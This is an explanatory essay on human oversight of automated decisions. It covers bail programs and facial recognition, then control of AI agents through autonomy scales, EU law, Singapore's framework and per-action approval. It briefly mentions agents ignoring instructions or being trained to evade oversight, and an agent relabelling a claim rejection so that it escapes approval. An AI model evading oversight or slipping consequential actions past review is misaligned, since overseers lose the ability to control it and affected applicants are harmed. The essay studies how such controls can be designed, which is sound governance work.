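The police deny that they arrested Dillon on the match alone. Two witnesses had also picked him out of a set of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The ACLU of Minnesota explains why this kind of confirmation is weak. The software selects a face because it resembles the suspect, so that face is likely to look more like the suspect than the other five faces in the line-up. A witness can therefore make the same mistake as the software, in which case the identification adds almost no information.

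Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, treated a face recognition match only as a lead, but a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly without properly verifying who he was. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed in November 2026. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". An officer's second look at the same two photographs should not count as corroboration.

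### Explanations, opacity and difficulty

Explanations can make people rely more on wrong outputs, although lawmakers often hope they will help people reject them. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 308 people who answered factual questions with the help of a language model. When the model explained its answers, participants relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

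A fluent explanation can therefore persuade people without helping them check the answer, whereas a source gives them something to compare it with. This supports the American exemption for clinical software where the exemption leads developers to show doctors the relevant treatment guideline. The case for exempting software that only generates a paragraph justifying its advice is much weaker.

Explanations can help when they make checking an AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. In five experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard to solve alone, explanations that people could check quickly reduced their reliance on wrong answers. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less, and higher pay for correct answers also made people more careful. People can't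 check a prediction about a defendant as directly as a route through a maze, which anyone can trace.

Neither bail program in the courtroom studies was opaque. Both combined a short list of known factors, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had received training on the scoring, but most of them still made poor overrides. Both programs in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also showed how each characteristic had affected the rating. These studies are good evidence that being able to understand a program is not enough for people to check it well, but they do not measure how much worse the same people would have done with an opaque one.

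### Accuracy, time pressure and the order of decisions

The better an AI system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments, which found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it where it was not.

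Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a program's errors but also wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions:

| | Program wrong in 20% of cases | Program wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions without review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 100 | 10 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | 16 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 116 | about 30 |

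The same reviewer prevents 84 errors in the first case and adds about ten in the second. AI has improved greatly since most of the experiments in the survey were run, so more tasks now probably resemble the second case.

A reviewer may still be worth keeping when a program becomes accurate, because the table counts every error equally. A person who spoils 20 minor decisions may also stop the one that would have killed someone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the ability to detect errors from *synergy*, a more demanding goal in which human and AI together do better than either alone. A weapons operator who aborts an attack on a school bus is worth having even without synergy. For routine decisions where errors cause small and similar losses, the average error rate matters more, and reviewing only doubtful cases would probably work better than reviewing them all.

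Time pressure and the timing of a program's advice also affect people's accuracy. The psychologists Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had people look for dangerous objects in X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. People were less accurate when they had less time. A program's advice prevented this only when it appeared after they had inspected the image. Even then, people and program together mostly did worse than the program alone.

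Of the five properties, accuracy has the broadest evidence. The evidence on the order of decisions is also fairly good, since seeing an answer first affected both luggage screeners and people comparing faces, although a judge with a long file might react differently. Time pressure and difficulty clearly affect performance, but the experiments used brief tasks, so a legislator cannot infer from them how many minutes a benefit claim needs. The evidence is weakest for opacity, on which several European rulings rely heavily.

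Most of the rules set the level of human control without considering how accurate the program is or when the reviewer sees its output. Requiring reviewers to record their own view first would add little work, at least when they have enough information to form one. The mid-Atlantic judges could not do this because they read the program's recommendation in the same report as the facts of the case.

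### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022, after examining 41 policy documents from around the world, the American scholar Ben Green went further and argued that laws requiring human oversight may do harm as well as fail to help. These laws assume that people can provide such oversight, but the evidence mostly contradicts this. An agency can adopt a program that is too unreliable to run alone by promising that an official will check it. If the official misses an error, the agency and the developer can blame the official. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's claim that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

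The Florence police policy fits this description. The rule that a match is only a lead made the software look safe, because a detective would always investigate. When the alleged investigation was found to be inadequate, the lawsuit cited the policy as evidence against the detective.

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review and approve the plan. Adding a person to the process would not substitute for the evidence.

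The main difficulty is that these trials are slow. Dane County's final report appeared about six and a half years after the trial began, whereas developers now replace AI models every few months. A court would have to test its oversight with smaller experiments, such as planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and repeat them after major updates. A large agency could do this, but a test in one office may not predict what happens in another with less time or different staff.

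Green's rule could also keep a bad procedure in place when a better one is available. If an agency cannot prove that its oversight works, its officials continue to decide without the program, and they don't have to prove that they decide well. The mid-Atlantic judges might have done better by following the program than by using their own judgement. Agencies should therefore have to compare the proposed arrangement with the present one by the same measure. If the program does better alone than with a reviewer, the agency would still need to decide whether accuracy is all that matters.

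### Better reviewers, and reasons beyond accuracy

One reply to Green is that most of these experiments tested poorly prepared people in badly designed jobs. The facial examiners' results show that expertise can make a large difference, though this may be due to how examiners are selected as well as how they are trained. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override a program, continuously monitoring the results, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Bail judges could learn from such data which kinds of override usually go wrong.

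Designers can also give people work that suits them better. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the program gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the program decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. The method spares them the easy cases, but nobody checks the cases in which the program's only answer is wrong.

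The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight show why a single improvement is rarely enough. The experiments contain failures of all four:

- **Causal power:** The judicial officers in Dane County could set bail, but bail seems to have had little influence on whether people committed new crimes.
- **Epistemic access:** The passport officers had both photographs but could not reliably tell whether they showed the same person.
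- **Self-control:** A luggage screener with 4.5 seconds per image may want to look again but has no time to do so.
- **Fitting intentions:** Some of the European professionals said in interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

Elections can distort intentions too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges who faced re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. The judges probably feared blame, which more training would not have fixed.

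Another reply is that human control has purposes other than accuracy. A judge who detains someone can be answerable for the decision even if a program would have predicted better. But according to Sterz and colleagues, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible. A clerk who has ten seconds per file and no way to check the output lacks the knowledge, so blaming the clerk is both unfair and useless. Responsibility is therefore a good reason for human control only if the person really makes the decision.

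Dignity is a different kind of reason for human control. Someone who may go to jail can reasonably want a person to listen before deciding, even if this doesn't reduce errors. The hearings in the mid-Atlantic city hardly offered that. The judges generally decided from the report beforehand, the defendant appeared by video from the jail, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. If dignity is the reason for human control, the law should guarantee a hearing in which the defendant can still change the judge's mind.

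Such hearings take time, and a court could save some of that time by treating release and detention differently. Canada's work-permit tool can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone. A bail program could similarly release people whom it rates as low-risk, unless the prosecutor objects. A human judge would hear everyone else, so nobody would go to jail without a hearing. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained 12% of the people whom the program would have released, and most of those judges made poor overrides, so releasing such people without a hearing would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

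## AI agents: when the properties change during use

A bail program does the same job at every hearing, so a court can decide in advance how much control its judges need. Most bridge rules suit systems like this, whose task, setting and way of working are known before use. They are harder to apply to an *AI agent*, because it works out for itself how to reach a goal and may take on new tasks during use.

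*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features of an agent. An agent breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools such as databases or email, carries out intermediate steps without asking each time, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. A chatbot can write a refusal letter, while an agent may also send it and close the file. The AI Act does not define agents, but they meet its definition of an AI system.

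Agents can also work for much longer before anyone looks at the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model completes it only half the time. It counts length as the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. The longer the job an agent can take on, the more often the task and setting may change after a single instruction.

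### One claim at a benefits office

Suppose a town's welfare office has an agent that can read case files, write letters, update claims and pay suppliers. An employee tells it to deal with a month-old housing benefit claim. The agent finds that a payslip is missing and drafts a letter asking for it. The payslip arrives in Portuguese, so the agent orders a translation, calculates that the applicant earns €40 a month too much to qualify, and rejects the claim. It then pays the translator's €60 invoice.

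| | Drafting the letter | Rejecting the claim | Paying the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking for a document | Deciding on an entitlement | Transferring money |
| Setting | Office correspondence | Social benefits | Accounts |
| Harm from a mistake | An employee has to correct the draft | The applicant may lose their home | The office may lose €60 |
| Suitable control | An employee reads the letter before it goes out | An official decides after reading the payslip | Automatic payment of small sums to known suppliers, approval for the rest |

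Article 22 of the GDPR would require a human to take part in the rejection unless an exception applied, and the AI Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. Paying an invoice does not normally make a system high-risk. The employee had not mentioned a rejection or a payment in the instruction. The same model performed all three steps, but the control they need ranges from a quick look to a human decision.

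The required control can vary even between steps of the same kind. If the translator's invoice gives new bank details, it may be fraudulent, so somebody should phone the translator before paying it. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. If the agent misread the payslip, the official may see a calculation that looks correct but uses the wrong income. The official's decision then protects the applicant only if the official checks the payslip.

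### A scale of agent autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

1. **Operator:** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over directly.
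4. **Approver:** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. **Observer:** The agent works alone. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch.

A higher number means less human control, as on the weapons and court scales. The welfare office could allow level 5 for small invoices but would need level 1 or 2 for rejections, so no single level suits the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless uses this scale to sort whole agent systems and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

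The scale also does not guarantee that a human is involved. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, and that may be another AI agent. An agent at level 1 could therefore take all its instructions from a second agent. A law that used this scale to secure human control would have to specify that the user must be a human.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, since even a very capable agent can ask permission before every step. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, for example if the welfare office connected the agent to its payment system. But the certificate would not help with an agent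 that moves from writing letters to issuing rejections using tools it already has.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for the certificates is less convincing. An evaluator would first run the agent without help and then add human involvement until it succeeded often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs, which can be less than the human control the applicant is owed. An agent that processed claims accurately by itself would count as level 5, even if the law required an official to decide. The test also ties autonomy to ability again, although Feng and colleagues want to keep them separate.

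### Oversight for each action under EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that fits the risks, autonomy and context of use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that for high-risk agents, someone must decide what oversight each action needs before the agent carries it out. They suggest sorting actions into a hierarchy of domain, process, type of decision and individual action. A rejection at the welfare office would inherit the risk rating of housing claims, and live information could then raise it. The applicant's income is only €40 over the limit, so a small error could change the result. This rejection therefore needs a closer look than one where the income is €2,000 over.

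According to Nannini and colleagues, no existing tool for controlling agents does this. They distinguish permission, which blocks forbidden actions, from authority, which means the right person makes an informed decision. The office's software may stop the agent from paying more than €500, but it must also send a doubtful housing claim to someone who knows the rules and has time to read it.

Their legal conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 14, which never mentions individual actions, so a provider could argue that one set of measures for the whole agent is enough. That argument is weak for the office agent, because checking everything would waste time on draft letters, while checking only a sample would be too little for rejections. Nannini and colleagues consider it necessary for a human to intervene beforehand only where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable, for example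 because nobody can undo the action. The high-risk rules for public benefits do not apply until December 2027, which gives developers some time to build better tools.

Waiting for an official could hold up all the agent's work. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend suspending only the actions that depend on the official's answer. The agent could pay the translator while the official considers the claim, but could not tell the applicant the result.

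### Changing behaviour and mistaken settings

An agent's behaviour can change even when its model is frozen, because the agent may keep a memory of earlier cases. If officials often accept late payslips from self-employed applicants, the office agent might record this and stop chasing those applicants for documents. It would then treat similar claims differently.

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Nannini and colleagues do not think this covers an agent that chooses among tools the provider has tested and documented. Retraining on data from actual use may count if the provider did not plan for it. The hardest case is gradual drift, when an agent builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools, because no one changed it at any single moment.

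They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot satisfy the Act if its provider cannot trace such drift. They recommend regularly saving a version of the agent's tools, memory and rules and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. That would help the office find out when the agent stopped asking for payslips. It would also let an official approve or reverse the change, as the French rule on self-revising algorithms requires.

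People can also be wrong about the environment an agent is operating in. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported four incidents in which models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Feng and colleagues suggest that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in closed environments. A rule that allowed this would need an independent check that the environment was closed.

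### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026 Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework and revised it in May.

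IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning what it can do, from its autonomy in deciding how to do it. An agent that can only read files has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it. The risk assessment covers how much harm a mistake could do, including whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely a mistake is. That likelihood depends partly on the agent's autonomy and exposure to outside content.

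IMDA wants organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, then require human approval at important points. These include high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments or messages, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the task. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something new that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default, which resembles the strict default for weapons.

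The IT automation company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests for technical support by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status enquiries | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample |
| 30% | Repairing failed connections between systems | The agent finds the cause and proposes a repair, and an engineer must approve it |
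| 10% | Security changes, releasing software | The agent does not touch these |

These bridge rules are clear, and Dayos set them before the agent started work. But a request can be riskier than its category suggests. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, yet if an impostor requests one, resetting the password again will not recover any files the impostor has copied. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, so the case study does not show how well the categories work.

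### Classifying an agent by its worst possible action

A legislator could require the control that suits the most serious thing an agent can do. The welfare office's agent would then count as a benefits system even while it drafts a letter. This rule is easy to apply before use, because nobody has to predict which steps the agent will choose. Nannini and colleagues similarly advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

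The drawback is that harmless work gets the same expensive control as dangerous work. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard can do almost anything an employee could do at a desk, so nearly all of them would fall into the highest class. Similarly, nearly all current court software would go to level 0 if the strictest property always determined the level. An official also can't tell from the classification which of the agent's actions to look at.

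### Restricting the agent to approved tasks

An organisation can instead limit the agent to tasks and settings it has assessed, so that an ordinary bridge rule works again. In another of IMDA's case studies, agents at Bank of Singapore extract information from customers' documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The agents start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they make no decisions about customers.

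Limits on what an agent can do have to be set outside the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may ignore an instruction, and that its training may even have rewarded it for evading oversight. An agent that summarises emails should therefore be technically unable to send or delete them. The welfare office could let its agent prepare a rejection but give only officials the function that issues one. This would be a stronger safeguard than an approval button, because the agent could not reject a claim even if it failed to request approval.

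Restrictions take work to maintain and make the agent less useful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating a coding agent as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability. The office agent could not order a translation unless somebody had foreseen the need for one. Restrictions also do not prevent harm from permitted actions. An agent that is allowed to read case files and write to applicants can send one applicant's payslip to another. Permissions that changed with the circumstances would help, but IMDA notes that current systems typically fix them in advance.

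### Approving actions one by one

Requiring approval for each action comes closest to matching human control to an agent's changing properties. The Chinese company Tencent uses a version of this for its coding agent CodeBuddy, another IMDA case study. By default, the agent can read files freely but must ask before it changes a file or makes a network request. Users can relax these settings for low-risk projects. If a command looks suspicious, the system can ask again even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

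If the agent asks for approval of every action, the number of requests quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose the welfare office's agent handles 200 claims a day and takes 30 actions on each. At 20 seconds per approval, the 6,000 approvals would take more than 33 hours, the daily work of over four people. If officials reviewed only 40 rejections and ten unusual payments, they could spend ten minutes on each, for a total of just over eight hours.

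Anthropic's figures suggest that people pay less attention as they review more of an agent's requests. Users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of individual requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 20 seconds per request, the welfare office's reviewers would reach their fiftieth in about 17 minutes.

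Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own files. But the decline during a session fits what other experiments have found about attention, and it is a strong argument against asking for approval too often.

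Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people evidently engage more with a plan than with one command in a long series. Approving a plan is still no substitute for approving the rejection of a welfare claim, because the agent may discover the decisive fact only after it has started. In the welfare office example, nobody had seen the payslip when the employee gave the instruction.

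Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's report on an Anthropic study. In Baum and Laux's terms, they replace many gates (approvals) with a switch (the ability to interrupt). Interrupting the agent may be enough for a programmer who can see that it is going wrong and restore yesterday's code, but it would not help an applicant who has already received a rejection.

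### Combining the three

The welfare office could consider the worst action its agent could take to find out which laws apply, and then remove the powers the agent does not need. Officials would issue every rejection themselves. The payment system would pay known suppliers up to €500 without approval, but only to the bank account on file. An employee would read each letter before it went out, at least until the office had tested how often the letters contained mistakes or other people's data. Somebody would also compare a sample of claims every month to find problems that are invisible in a single case. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight.

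The office would still have to decide which actions need approval, and it should not leave that decision to the agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. It might, for example, record a claim as "closed, documents missing" without treating this as a rejection, even though the applicant would lose the benefit. The approval rule should therefore cover any change to a claim that stops or refuses a payment, however the agent labels it.
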